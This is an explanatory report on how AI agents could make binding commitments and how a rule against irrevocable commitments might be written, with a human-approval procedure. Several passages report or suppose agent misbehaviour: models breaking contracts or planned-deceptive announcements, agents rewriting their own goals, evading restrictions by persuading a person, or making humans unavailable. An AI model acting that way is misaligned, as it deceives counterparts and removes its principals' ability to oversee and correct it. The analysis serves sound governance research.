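The deposit in the chicken example works only if the contract receives a reliable report of whether the agent Swerved. Chan and colleagues see this need for reliable information as the main limitation of smart contracts. For instance, a smart contract cannot enforce terms about a building's appearance without a reliable digital source of information about the building.

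Oracles solve part of the problem. In a common design, several servers fetch the same data independently and suspicious answers are filtered out, which works as long as not too many servers are dishonest. But as Allen and colleagues explain, an oracle can only ensure that a weather report came from a particular website, not that the report is accurate.

This affects who can undo a commitment. If the delivery report in the escrow example comes from a database that the buyer controls, the buyer can withhold the report and collect the refund after 30 June. The buyer can therefore cancel in practice, even though the contract has no cancel function.

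*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) draws on other weaknesses that automated trading on blockchains had already exposed. It questions a common assumption in research on cooperation between AIs, that agents can simply commit. Decentralized devices don't depend on a single trusted party, but somebody still has to decide the order in which transactions enter the record. Whoever does so can see other agents' commitments first and place their own just before or after them.

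Sun and colleagues also expected agents to compete to make the commitment that the others must respond to. An agent could win this commitment race by moving early or by delaying its rivals, for example by disrupting the network so that their commitments don't get through.

One way to make sure that a program keeps its commitment is to produce a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. In 2023, this made models about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, take 10 to 20 times as long to run. Another way is to monitor the program and penalise violations, which was more common because it was technically easier. Penalties work badly if a rare violation can bring an enormous gain, and Sun and colleagues mention incidents in which exploiting this imbalance caused a $20 million loss.

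### Who holds the keys

Anyone who has the private key to a blockchain account, a secret number used to sign transactions, controls the money in it. If an agent has the only copy, its principal can't take the money back unless the agent cooperates. The agent can still spend the money as it likes, so having the only key doesn't bind it, but the principal can no longer overrule it. A commitment that the principal could have revoked with the key may therefore be irrevocable.

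Embedded wallets, which *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes, fall between these extremes. The company Privy is a leading provider. A common design splits the key into shares, typically among the user's devices, the wallet service and a recovery channel, and requires a certain number of them to produce a signature. The principal can still recover the money only if they can bring together enough shares without the agent.

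Secure hardware can also bind the people who run the agent. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a chip designed to run a program without letting the machine's owner read or alter it. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running. Allen and colleagues describe TEEs as a replacement for a promise to run certain code "verbatim". *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) proposes keeping an agent's keys in a TEE, where even its host can't reach them, and having its wallet reject any transaction that lacks a valid attestation. The operator could then no longer change the agent's program and keep using the money, but they could still switch the machine off.

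A counterpart can check the attestation, but it has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody has found a flaw in the hardware. It also has to know what the attested program does. If the owner keeps the code secret, the attestation shows that the agent is running a particular program, but not that the program will keep a promise. Allen and colleagues discuss having a language model audit the secret code inside the TEE and publish its verdict. They consider the reliability of such audits an open question, especially if someone writes the code to fool them.

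*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues against giving agents sole control of a key at all, and recommends delegated authority with spending caps and emergency revocation.

### Successors and subagents

An agent can also hand a decision to another agent whose instructions it can't change. Suppose the buyer in Schelling's house example uses an AI agent, which starts a subagent with instructions to offer $16,000 and walk away from anything higher. If the subagent has sole authority over the purchase, the first agent can no longer raise the offer. Whoever can stop or replace the subagent, usually the principal or the company that runs it, can restore that option.

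The seller can audit the subagent's instructions, but also needs to know that the subagent will follow them and that the first agent can't send a second subagent with a higher limit. The two AIs in CLR's example, which lock in their successors' demands, face the same problem.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) mention a version in which each side submits a program to act for it. The programs can inspect or simulate each other beforehand to verify that they will behave as agreed.

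A delegate doesn't need fixed instructions if it has different incentives from its principal. Leskelä gives the example of a manager whose job is to keep a company in a market regardless of profit. Such a manager will resist a new competitor even when a purely profit-seeking owner would give way. But if the delegate is as complex as its principal, its intentions may be just as hard to verify. Leskelä suggests training it for a single negotiation in a way that the other side can observe, though someone more generally capable would probably still have to carry out the deal.

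Simple automatic mechanisms are easier to check, but they work badly in unexpected situations. Leskelä gives the example of the Soviet nuclear control systems, which were presumably built so that sensor readings alone could trigger retaliation. She notes that nuclear deterrence has nearly led to mistaken launches because of things like unusual weather. The Soviet Union also told outsiders little about its systems, so the systems could do little to deter them.

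### Changes to the agent itself

An agent's behaviour depends on its weights (the numbers set during training), its memory of earlier work, and the standing instructions it receives with each task. An agent that can alter any of these could try to make itself keep a commitment. For example, it could write "never accept less than 60 per cent" into its standing instructions, or retrain itself to prefer refusing anything less. Becoming updateless would be a more sweeping change. These changes make the agent less likely to choose certain options, but do not physically remove them.

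Memory and instructions are the easiest things for an agent to change, but also the easiest to change back, because anyone with access to the text can edit it. Current models also don't follow instructions reliably enough for this to be a strong commitment. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents tended to break contracts when doing so benefited them. Prompts that prohibited this or gave them incentives based on repeated dealings made breaches less common, but often substantially reduced what the agents achieved.

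New weights are harder for the agent itself to reverse, since an agent that no longer wants to give way has no reason to retrain itself again. Its principal may still be able to restore an earlier copy. Chan and colleagues point out that if a commitment depends on modified weights, the user can shut the agent down. Doing so cancels a threat that only the agent could carry out. If the agent had promised to do some work, the work doesn't get done unless the principal assigns it to another agent. If the agent has already locked money in a smart contract with no cancel function, shutting it down won't get the money back.

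A counterpart would find any of this hard to verify. It can't read intentions from an agent's weights, and it would need to know whether the principal has kept an unmodified copy. Leskelä thinks that advanced AIs might eventually redesign themselves to be easier to understand, because this would help them make deals, but that even a thorough inspection of such an agent might miss something it had secretly changed in its environment beforehand.

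### Legal contracts, promises and reputation

A party to a legal contract can't walk away at no cost. AI agents aren't legal entities, so the contract has to bind the person or company behind the agent, who can often get out by paying compensation or if the other side releases them. To check the commitment, a counterpart has to read the terms and find out who is behind the agent. Chan and colleagues propose linking agents to legal identities, which could provide evidence that an agent made a contract on behalf of a particular principal. They leave open when commitments between agents should be legally enforceable.

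*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes forms that agents' agreements can take, from a few notes on a napkin to pages of legal language to executable code, and tests how language-model agents negotiate with several of them. The agents performed poorly when the two sides were in unequal positions. Ordinary language can express terms that code can't, but someone has to interpret them and make sure the parties comply. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* concludes that compliance will require real institutional incentives, because otherwise principals may encourage their agents to break contracts for profit. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) has a more ambitious goal, judging by its subtitle, "Commitments AI Agents Cannot Break".

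A public promise leaves the agent free to break it and is backed only by the agent's reputation. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such promises hold. Three leading models played six games in groups, over ten rounds. In each round, the agents stated their intentions privately, announced an action publicly and then acted.

When agents broke their announcements, they had mostly planned to do so from the start. In the conditions with the most deception, they had planned more than 90 per cent of these breaches. The same model could be completely honest in one game and break almost every announcement in another. Models also differed in whether they treated announcements as binding or non-binding, which led to gaps in their payoffs that appeared immediately and lasted all ten rounds. An agent's honesty in one setting is therefore weak evidence that it will keep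 its word in another, and two agents may not agree on whether an announcement is a promise.

A public record of an agent's past behaviour could help its counterparts decide whether to trust it. ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, defines registries for agents' identities and reputations. But a blockchain also preserves any false claims recorded on it. Allen and colleagues also point out that an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm, and that its operator may be anonymous. Leskelä adds that most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do when the stakes are high. Reputation is therefore least informative about high-stakes disputes, where commitments matter most.

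### What deployed agents can bind

The survey by Allen and co-authors finds AI and crypto "still in the very early stages of meaningful integration", which is more telling because several of the co-authors work for blockchain companies. So far, decentralised technology has mainly been used to manage payments between agents.

Allen and colleagues reject the claim, made by some projects, that giving an agent a wallet makes it autonomous. A wallet lets an agent trade and pay without a person approving each transaction, but operators can still shut down the servers the agent runs on, and conventional financial systems can offer the same automation. A wallet alone doesn't commit an agent to anything, though it gives the agent money it could lock into a contract.

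Much of the current activity concerns small payments. In July 2025, the internet company Cloudflare introduced a feature that lets website owners charge AI crawlers for access, and developers are working on protocols such as x402 for automatic micropayments over the web. A payment on a blockchain is final because no operator can reverse it. But paying for a web page limits an agent's later choices only by leaving it with less money.

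Payments through x402 and similar protocols mostly use stablecoins, tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar. Two large issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze their tokens and do so in response to sanctions requests. An escrow with no cancel function might therefore still fail to pay the seller. This makes the commitment less certain but not revocable, because the issuer isn't on the committing side.

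Nearly half of the blocks on Ethereum, which are batches of transactions, now come from infrastructure that uses secure hardware. Companies that assemble blocks can run their algorithms in a trusted execution environment (TEE) to commit to handling transactions in a certain way. This example involves companies rather than AI agents, but it shows that the hardware can support a narrow commitment about how a program treats its inputs. The commitment doesn't require the company to keep the program running.

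RockyBot, a trading bot made by Modulus Labs, uses cryptographic proofs to let others verify that a particular model produced a result, even if its weights are secret. The proofs can't show that the model trades well, and they don't oblige its owner to keep using it. The method is also far too slow for leading language models. In a Modulus Labs benchmark, a proof took about a minute for networks with only about 18 million parameters. By comparison, running a model in secure hardware adds less than 7 per cent in computing overhead.

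These systems can commit money, fix how transactions are handled, or fix which model is used for a calculation. None of them is a documented case of an agent binding itself before a dispute to make a rival give way.

### What a general method would need

Leskelä names three properties that matter for commitment methods. A method should be generally programmable, meaning that agents can use it for a wide range of commitments. It shouldn't depend much on how the agents are built, and the resources it requires should be modest compared with what the agents stand to gain. None of the methods she considers obviously has these properties.

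Agents of any design can use smart contracts, but these contracts can't express commitments that depend on facts no oracle can supply. An agent could in principle modify itself to commit to almost any behaviour, but whether anyone else can verify the change depends heavily on how the agent is built. Leskelä also considers an arbitrator, a system with far more computing power than the agents, which would examine them and verify what they intend to do. This might work for many kinds of agents and commitments, but it could cost more than the resulting deals are worth.

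She also expects promises to be easier to make credible than threats, because verifying a commitment often takes effort from the other side, and the target of a threat has little reason to help. But she makes an exception for simple automatic mechanisms, which are well suited to destructive threats and may be unable to represent complex trade agreements. Smart contracts have some of this bias toward threats. A contract that destroys a deposit if its owner gives way needs only a few lines of code and one reliable report. A supply agreement that allows for late deliveries, faulty parts and changed orders is much harder to program.

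## What the proposals say and which commitments they would forbid

The three-part restriction has not yet been written as a rule, and the researchers whose work comes closest to it have not called for one. Researchers have called for more work on how AIs should bargain, for limits on where AIs may make commitments, and for care not to rule out safer ways of settling disputes. OpenAI and Anthropic have published instructions to their models on irreversible actions and human oversight, which would cover some irrevocable commitments but not others.

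### What researchers have asked for

In 2022, three researchers at CLR wrote a series of forum posts about conflict between AIs with very general abilities. They tentatively concluded that one of the most promising lines of technical research was to work out how AIs should bargain, so that an AI that faithfully serves its overseers doesn't lock in a catastrophic decision on their behalf. They weren't asking for AIs to commit less, because they thought that AIs able to commit credibly and disclose private information could avoid some kinds of conflict. They also warned that developers might lock in designs without these abilities.

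In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024, last updated May 2025), Finnveden lists research he would like to see on cooperation between AIs. He mentions commitment races as an example of the risk of learning too much, and suggests working out which information AIs should be glad to have and which calls for precautions. He also proposes using AIs to search for deals that people then read and approve. He speculates that an AI might be able to explore more offers than a human negotiator because its principal could dismiss a remark as an error, so showing interest in a poor-looking offer would reveal less. That advantage would disappear if everything the AI said were binding, but Finnveden doesn't suggest a limit on commitments.

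Hammond and colleagues (2025) propose specifying where AIs may make commitments and what they may commit to, which comes closest to a restriction. They cite the effort to keep AI systems out of the nuclear chain of command as an existing limit, and they think other high-stakes settings may need similar protection. They don't say which commitments should be forbidden in those settings. They also suggest making commitment devices less necessary, for instance by giving agents unique identifiers so that the agents can build reputations.

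In an agenda published in April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) makes a more modest request of AI companies. It plans to write a "pitch" asking the technical staff who make decisions about training and deployment to keep safe Pareto improvements possible where this takes few resources. CLR says it doesn't aim to push for expensive or far-reaching changes to training at this stage.

CLR is also wary of making agents too slow to commit. One kind of safe Pareto improvement is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what it originally cared about. This arguably works only if the agent adopts the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the surrogate goal would lose something if a threat against that goal were carried out, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. An agent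 that sets its demands first lacks that reason, and its rivals may not want to go along with the scheme. A rule that made agents delay every commitment could therefore block one of the commitments CLR most wants to protect.

### What developers have written

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 12 September 2025 added two principles for agents. An agent should act only within a scope explicitly or implicitly agreed with the user, and this scope covers permitted actions, subgoals and costs. The agent should also minimise and disclose irreversible actions, prefer reversible approaches and cause as little disruption as possible.

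The 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec mentions controlling side effects as one way to limit the harm from mistakes in carrying out a task (OpenAI, 2025). In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI similarly expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. The most recent update in the release notes is dated 18 August 2026, and the main changes OpenAI lists for it concern teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own abilities.

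These principles cover irrevocable commitments only on some readings. Signing a one-year supply contract deletes nothing and may involve no spending that day, so an agent might not classify it as an irreversible action. The agreed scope is a better safeguard, because a user who never authorised a contract can object that the agent exceeded that scope. But a user who tells an agent to "find us a supplier" may have implicitly authorised a contract without thinking about whether anyone could cancel it.

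OpenAI's white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) recommends that users approve actions such as large, irreversible financial transactions. It also suggests that actions a user can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. It leaves open whether some steps, such as forming a legal contract, should always need the user's approval.

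Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic's summary of the document puts being "broadly safe" first, which means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct the model during the current period of AI development. This would clearly forbid an agent from rewriting its own goals so that nobody could change them back. It probably wouldn't forbid an agent from locking its user's money in escrow, because people could still correct the agent even if they couldn't reverse the payment.

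Neither OpenAI's description of its principles for agents nor Anthropic's summary explicitly mentions irrevocable commitments. The companies may still have a rule against them, since a summary can omit rules that the full document contains, but the omission suggests that they don't consider these commitments among the most important dangers to explain. The companies have adopted a preference for reversible actions and human oversight, and the three-part restriction goes further than that.

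### A definition that someone could apply

A rule against irrevocable commitments needs a definition that an agent or an auditor could use. *Empty Commitments* (2026), which studies agents that promise what they can't deliver, describes a commitment as an action that one party owes another within a certain period once some condition holds, unless something releases it. Revocable and irrevocable commitments would differ only in the release condition.

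The definition below combines the three factors from Schelling's examples (who can cancel, at what cost and until when) with the size of the stakes. It is a construction for comparing possible rules, and nobody has adopted it. An agent's commitment falls under the restriction if more than an agreed amount is at stake and at least one of these is true:

- Nobody on the committing side has the authority and the means to cancel it.
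- Someone does, but they couldn't find out about a mistake and cancel in time.
- Cancelling would cost more than an agreed limit.

#### Who can cancel

A promise isn't revocable in this sense just because the other side can release the agent from it. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) study an office assistant that has promised Alice to book a room. They argue that nobody, however senior, may release the assistant except Alice or someone authorised by her or the operator's policy. If only Alice can call off the booking, the agent's side can't cancel it unless she agrees.

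Wei and colleagues also found that models often get this wrong. They tested six models in scripted workplace chats where someone tried to cancel a promise before it fell due. When the operator had not specified who could cancel a promise, Qwen3.8-27B dropped it in 89 per cent of runs after a colleague of the same rank told it to, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83 per cent. Adding a paragraph that explained who could cancel a promise largely fixed this in both models.

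Some smaller models had the opposite problem and carried out promises that had been cancelled. Qwen3.5-9B did this in 69 per cent of runs after Alice herself had cancelled. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then acted a few turns later when the condition was met. Stating the policy didn't help, but having the agent keep a ledger of its promises eliminated the problem in four of the five models tested with one. The definition therefore has to depend on whether a cancellation would actually stop the agent, or whatever the agent has set in motion, and not just on whether there is a formal right to cancel.

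#### Time, cost and stakes

The relevant period is the time between when someone could discover a mistake and when cancelling would no longer help. Being able to switch off a subagent at any moment is of little use to a principal if the subagent finishes negotiating in two seconds.

Setting the cost limit is harder. In the game of chicken, a deposit of 80 made swerving as bad as crashing. With a deposit of 79, the driver could technically still swerve, but would be only 1 better off than in a crash. A practical limit should therefore be far below the amount at which cancelling stops being worthwhile.

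Without a minimum for the stakes, the definition would stop an agent from buying a non-refundable cinema ticket. But the stakes have to include what other people could lose, because an agent's principal may have only a few dollars at risk when the agent sets up a program that will destroy a rival's data unless the rival pays.

### What a right to cancel is worth

A simple example shows what a principal gains by being able to cancel. Suppose a deal pays 10 with probability 0.8 and −40 with probability 0.2, and the principal learns which it will be only after agreeing to it. If the deal is irrevocable, its expected value is

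0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−40) = 0.

The principal might as well turn it down. Now suppose the principal can cancel for a fee of 5 after learning that the deal is bad. The expected value becomes

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7.

The right to cancel is worth 7, so the principal should be willing to pay up to 7 for it in advance. Its value falls as the cancellation fee rises. With a fee of 20, the deal is worth 4, and with a fee of 40 the deal is again worth nothing, because cancelling costs as much as going ahead.

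The calculation assumes that the principal always learns of a bad deal in time. If this happens only with probability *q*, the deal is worth 7*q*, so a principal who catches half of the bad deals gets 3.5. The principal may also cancel good deals by mistake. Each mistake costs 15, the 10 that the deal would have paid plus the fee of 5. If this happens to a share *r* of the good deals, the value is 7*q* − 12*r*. A principal who catches half of the bad deals but also cancels 30 per cent of the good ones gets −0.1, slightly worse than with no right to cancel.

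A ban would hurt the principal if the irrevocable deal is worth taking and the other side refuses a cancellation clause. Suppose the chance of the bad outcome is 0.1 instead of 0.2. The irrevocable deal is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, and the version with a cancellation fee of 5 is worth 8.5. A rule that requires a cancellation clause would leave the principal 3.5 better off if the other side agrees to one, and 5 worse off if it refuses.

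All of this concerns uncertainty about the deal and assumes the other side's behaviour is fixed. But in the game of chicken, a driver who could take back a commitment to drive straight would give the other driver less reason to swerve.

### Three ways to write the rule

The restriction could take the form of a list of forbidden devices, a limit on the cost of cancelling, or a general standard. Specific wording makes these easier to compare. The versions here are again invented examples, and the figure of 1,000 is arbitrary.

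- **Forbidden devices.** An agent may not lock assets in a program that its principal can't cancel, publish a cryptographic commitment, start another agent that its principal can't recall, or change its own weights, memory or standing instructions to fix a later choice.
- **Cost limit.** An agent may not make a commitment that would cost its principal more than 1,000 to cancel.
- **General standard.** An agent may not make a commitment that a careful principal would want to be able to undo and couldn't.

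A list is easy to check, because an auditor can search for the devices on it. But its author has to foresee every device, and an agent trying to commit itself can look for one that isn't listed. Shavit and colleagues describe how an agent could get around hard-coded restrictions generally, by emailing a person and persuading them to do what it may not do itself. An agent could get a person to sign an irrevocable contract in the same way.

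A cost limit restricts commitments by how much they would cost to undo, whichever device the agent uses. It works well when the contract names a cancellation fee and badly when backing out would damage a reputation, because that damage has no obvious price. The limit also has to apply to the total across all of an agent's open commitments. Otherwise, an agent could sign twenty contracts that each cost 900 to cancel and leave its principal facing 18,000 in cancellation fees.

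The general standard can cover commitment devices that nobody has thought of yet, and it can permit a useful escrow while forbidding a reckless one. Its weakness is that the agent has to apply it, often during a negotiation in which committing looks attractive. The pressure to commit early that Kokotajlo describes would affect the agent's judgement about whether the case at hand is an exception.

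Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgement in its models to giving them strict rules, since rules don't cover every situation. But it thinks clear rules make the most sense when mistakes would be very harmful, when the model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm rule would give others an incentive to manipulate the model. High-stakes irrevocable commitments seem to meet all three conditions. A rival may gain a lot by persuading an agent to lock in a bad deal, and a firm rule would leave less to argue about.

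Anthropic also warns that training a model to follow even a narrow rule can change its behaviour more broadly, especially if the model has to follow the rule when doing so helps nobody. An agent that learned to avoid every firm commitment might start treating its ordinary promises as optional. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the risk is a reason to keep the rule narrow and explain it to the agent.

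### Six cases

The three rules give different answers in most of the following cases.

| Case | Forbidden devices | Cost limit | General standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day lease for 900, no refund | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Escrow of 10,000 with no cancel function | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| Public vow never to negotiate | Allowed | Unclear | Probably forbidden |
| Subagent that must demand 60 per cent | Forbidden if the principal can't recall it | Allowed if the principal can stop it cheaply | Probably forbidden |
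| Disposition never to yield to threats | Forbidden if the agent adopts it itself | Unclear | Disputable |
| Sealed bid published as a hash, with a deposit of 500 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

Once the agent has signed the lease, nobody can get the 900 back, so the lease is irrevocable in the strict sense. It is harmless because the stakes are small and the commitment ends after a month. If the same lease cost 20,000, the cost limit would forbid it, but the list would still allow it.

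**The escrow** holds the payment for the machine part in the earlier example. The supplier has good reason to refuse an escrow that the buyer can cancel. A careful principal who needs the part might accept one without a cancel function, particularly since the money comes back after 30 June if the part doesn't arrive. The list and the cost limit would both block a sensible purchase unless a person approved it.

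Suppose a company's agent publicly vows never to negotiate with a certain group of creditors. The company can retract the vow with another announcement and face no legal penalty, so no forbidden device is involved. How much a retraction would hurt the company depends on who heard the vow and how they would respond. If its other creditors would see weakness and all demand better terms, the vow could bind the company as tightly as the promise of $2 binds the union officials. The vow also has no end date, which makes the company more likely to regret it as circumstances change.

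The principal may be able to stop the subagent at no cost, which satisfies the cost limit. But if the subagent works quickly, or contacts a rival that has also locked in 60 per cent, the principal may not learn of the problem until the dispute is over. A cost limit therefore needs a minimum time for cancelling, or it will allow the kind of clash that CLR describes.

A list that forbids agents from changing themselves wouldn't apply to a developer who trains a model never to yield to threats. The resulting agent would behave like one that had changed itself, and could clash with a rival in the same way. It is also unclear how hard the disposition would be to revoke. The developer could retrain or replace the model, but a user mid-dispute might only be able to switch to another agent. A reasonable principal might want an agent that can't be extorted, but the two AIs in Kokotajlo's example went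 to war over such a disposition because they defined bullying differently.

In the sealed-bid auction, each bidder publishes a hash of its bid, then reveals the bid once all the hashes are in. A hash is a short code computed from a text. If the text includes enough random characters, nobody can work out the text from the code, but anyone who later sees the text can check that it matches. This stops bidders from changing their bids after seeing the others, though a bidder can still back out by refusing to reveal its bid and forfeiting its deposit of 500. Cryptographers call this a commitment, and a list of forbidden devices might well include it, but it is cheap to revoke and makes the auction fairer. If the bid wins, the obligation to pay is a separate commitment that needs its own assessment.

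Dafoe and colleagues' distinction between unilateral and multilateral commitments helps to explain this pattern. A single agent can make a unilateral commitment alone, while a multilateral one, such as a legal contract, needs the consent of several parties. The lease and the escrow are multilateral. The agent may misjudge what its principal needs, but its commitment can't clash with the other side's, because both have agreed to the same terms. The vow, the subagent and the disposition are unilateral, so each could clash with a commitment the agent doesn't know about. If the list is meant to prevent commitment races, it treats these cases almost backwards, because it forbids the escrow and allows the vow.

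A workable rule would probably combine all three forms. A cost limit could cover purchases and contracts, with a higher limit for terms that both sides have seen. A short list could cover devices that are hard to price and can lead to conflict, such as agents that nobody can call back and lasting changes to an agent's own goals. The general standard would cover the rest, such as public vows, and the agent would ask a person when unsure. A ban on all irrevocable commitments would be simpler, but it would also forbid commitments such as a lease.

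### Measuring lost options

A formula that measured how many options an action removes could replace some of this judgement. AI safety researchers developed such measures in the late 2010s while trying to stop agents from causing needless damage in pursuit of a goal.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018. It compares the agent's current situation with a baseline, such as the one it would be in if it had done nothing. For every possible state of the world, the measure asks how easily the agent could still reach that state from each of the two situations, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (immediately). Where the current situation is worse, the difference counts as a loss. The penalty is the average loss over all states:

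penalty = average over states *s* of max(0, *R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*)).

Here *R*(*x*, *s*) measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to *s*. An agent that breaks a vase receives a penalty because it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

This measure fits commitments poorly, as the game of chicken shows. Suppose states differ only in whether the driver has Swerved and whether they still have their deposit money, which gives four states. For simplicity, count each state as either reachable (1) or not (0). Before committing, the driver can reach all four, since they can always give the money away. Throwing out the steering wheel removes both states in which the driver has Swerved, for a penalty of 2/4, or 0.5. Leaving a deposit that the driver forfeits by Swerving removes only the state in which they have Swerved and kept the money, for a penalty of 0.25.

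That penalty is the same whether the deposit is 50 or 90, although a deposit of 50 leaves the driver free in practice and one of 90 doesn't. A driver who becomes determined never to Swerve incurs no penalty, because the measure depends on which states the driver could reach by some course of action, and the driver could still turn the wheel. It therefore misses commitments that work by changing the agent's own behaviour, including updatelessness.

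Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses goals instead of states. It compares how well the agent could achieve each of a set of auxiliary goals, which may be chosen at random, after an action and after doing nothing. The penalty grows with the difference in either direction, so an agent is also penalised for gaining power. If one auxiliary goal is to keep money, a deposit of 90 brings a larger penalty than one of 50. But the result depends on which goals are in the set, and the method still measures only what the agent could achieve if it tried, so it can miss a change in what the agent is willing to do. Researchers tested both methods mainly in small grid worlds, and later tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a larger simulated environment.

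More recent work measures the options of the people around an AI instead of the AI's own, which can reverse the conclusion about commitments. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) gives the example of a machine that can perform task A, perform task B or do neither. It can also commit to performing A if a person presses button 1 and B if they press button 2. The commitment leaves the machine only one action after each button press, but it lets the person decide which task gets done. A measure of human power therefore favours the commitment, although a penalty on the machine's lost options would discourage it.

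*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proves, more generally, that if a machine is designed to preserve people's power to achieve their goals, it is optimal for it to commit to the policy it would follow without a commitment. The machine does the same things either way, but the commitment lets the person plan around its actual policy instead of guessing, so they can achieve each of their goals at least as well as they could without it. The proof assumes that the commitment itself doesn't change which outcomes satisfy the person's goals.

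These results show why a rule can't simply minimise the number of options an agent gives up. An agent that promises its principal to stop whenever told to has given up an option, and most people who favour the restriction would want it to make that promise. But the results are about commitments to a person who benefits from knowing what the machine will do, so they don't show that an agent should bind itself against a rival. The proof also assumes that the machine already has the right policy when it commits.

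### Who may lift the rule

The restriction seems to contradict itself, because an agent that commits never to bind itself has apparently just bound itself. If the agent adopts the rule by permanently changing its own goals, the contradiction is real, since the rule forbids such changes.

The contradiction disappears if people impose the rule and can lift it. The agent then isn't binding itself, and the rule passes its own test because someone with the authority to cancel it can do so without unbearable losses. The agent itself must still be unable to drop the rule, or the rule would achieve nothing. An agent would most want to drop it just before a dispute, when committing first would be worth 30 in the game of chicken.

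Users are an obvious choice to hold the power to lift the restriction, but they may have the same incentive to commit as their agents. A user whose agent is about to lose a negotiation would gain by letting it make an irrevocable commitment, and a rival who expects this will want to commit even sooner. The developer usually has less at stake in any single dispute, but will also be under pressure to lift the restriction if competitors sell agents that can commit and customers prefer them.

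Wei and colleagues' reasoning about promises suggests another way to decide whether a principal can waive a restriction. In their account, the right to release someone from a promise depends on whom the promise is owed to, and seniority alone doesn't confer it. If a restriction exists only to protect the principal from an agent's mistakes, the principal should be able to waive it. If it also protects other people from clashes between agents, the principal's consent isn't enough, just as drivers can't exempt themselves from the speed limit.

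OpenAI's Model Spec illustrates how a rule on commitments could let users waive some protections but not others, though OpenAI hasn't proposed such a rule at any level. Since September 2025, the document's order of authority has been Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline, and nothing in a conversation can override a Root rule. A rule meant to protect only the user could sit at the User level, where the user could waive it, while one meant to protect others would belong at Root. Even a Root rule wouldn't be permanent, since OpenAI's release notes list four updates to the document between September 2025 and August 2026.

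An agent would also need to recognise a genuine instruction to lift the rule, because otherwise a rival's agent could lift it by sending a chat message. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, Alice sometimes cancelled her request and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead. Without a stated policy, five of the six models followed the colleague in 67 to 100 per cent of runs, while gpt-6.1-sol did so in 8 per cent. With a policy, the rate fell to 11 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B but stayed at about 90 per cent for two of the smaller models.

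Finally, there may be nobody left to lift the rule. CLR imagines developers who forbid their AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, even if doing so would prevent further harm. CLR suggests an exception that allows surrogate goals when it is impossible to check with humans, and thinks this would add little risk of the AI's values going wrong. The exception would have to be narrow, because an agent that wanted to bind itself would have a reason to conclude that nobody was available, or even to make humans unavailable.

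## Leaving binding commitments to humans

The third part of the restriction reserves binding precommitments for people. An agent may explore, bargain and draft, but it must stop and ask before agreeing to anything its principal couldn't get out of. Finnveden's suggestion that AIs search for deals which people then read and approve is similar, but it doesn't cover what the agent does while it waits or what the person needs to see. The hypothetical procedure below fills in those details. No developer has adopted it.

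### The procedure

1. The agent recognises that a proposed term would bind its principal. It checks who could cancel the term, by when and at what cost, and how much everyone affected stands to lose.
2. It drafts the term and lists the ways it could clash with commitments that the principal or others have made or may be about to make.
3. It holds a revocable position in the meantime. It can keep discussing details and say what it will recommend, but it doesn't call any offer final.
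4. A person with authority over that kind of commitment signs or declines. If nobody answers, the agent doesn't sign.

Suppose a food company's agent is looking for cold storage. At 11 a.m. a warehouse's agent offers space for three years at 40,000 a year if the company agrees to store its frozen goods nowhere else. The contract does not allow early termination, and the offer expires at 5 p.m.

The company's agent works out that nobody on its side could cancel and that 120,000 is at stake, so the term would be binding. It lists three possible clashes. Another of the company's agents is negotiating with a second warehouse, and the exclusivity clause would rule out that deal. A supermarket that buys from the company may require storage closer to its shops. The warehouse may have offered the same space to someone else, and the agent cannot check this. The agent also drafts an alternative that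 lets the company leave on 60 days' notice for a fee of 6,000.

While it waits, the agent tells the warehouse that the price looks acceptable but that it can't bind the company. It asks its colleague not to sign anything with the second warehouse. At 2 p.m. the head of logistics reads both versions, rejects the exclusivity clause and approves the alternative at up to 43,000 a year. The warehouse settles for 42,000. The company pays 2,000 a year more than the original offer, and in return it can leave if the supermarket objects.

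The procedure depends most on the agent recognizing when a commitment is binding, because a human can't decline a term that the agent never passed on. A payment system that requires a second, human signature would catch some of the commitments an agent fails to pass on, but not a careless promise in a chat.

### What the human signature protects against

A language model picks up attitudes to bargaining in training, such as what share it considers fair and how readily it punishes a rival. Few people have examined these attitudes, and nobody has tested them in disputes with very high stakes. If the agent can sign binding commitments, those commitments will stand even if its attitudes are later found to be foolish, whereas a human can still reject a proposal that the agent has only drafted. If Kokotajlo's two AIs had needed approval before binding themselves to punish bullying, someone could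 have asked how other people define bullying.

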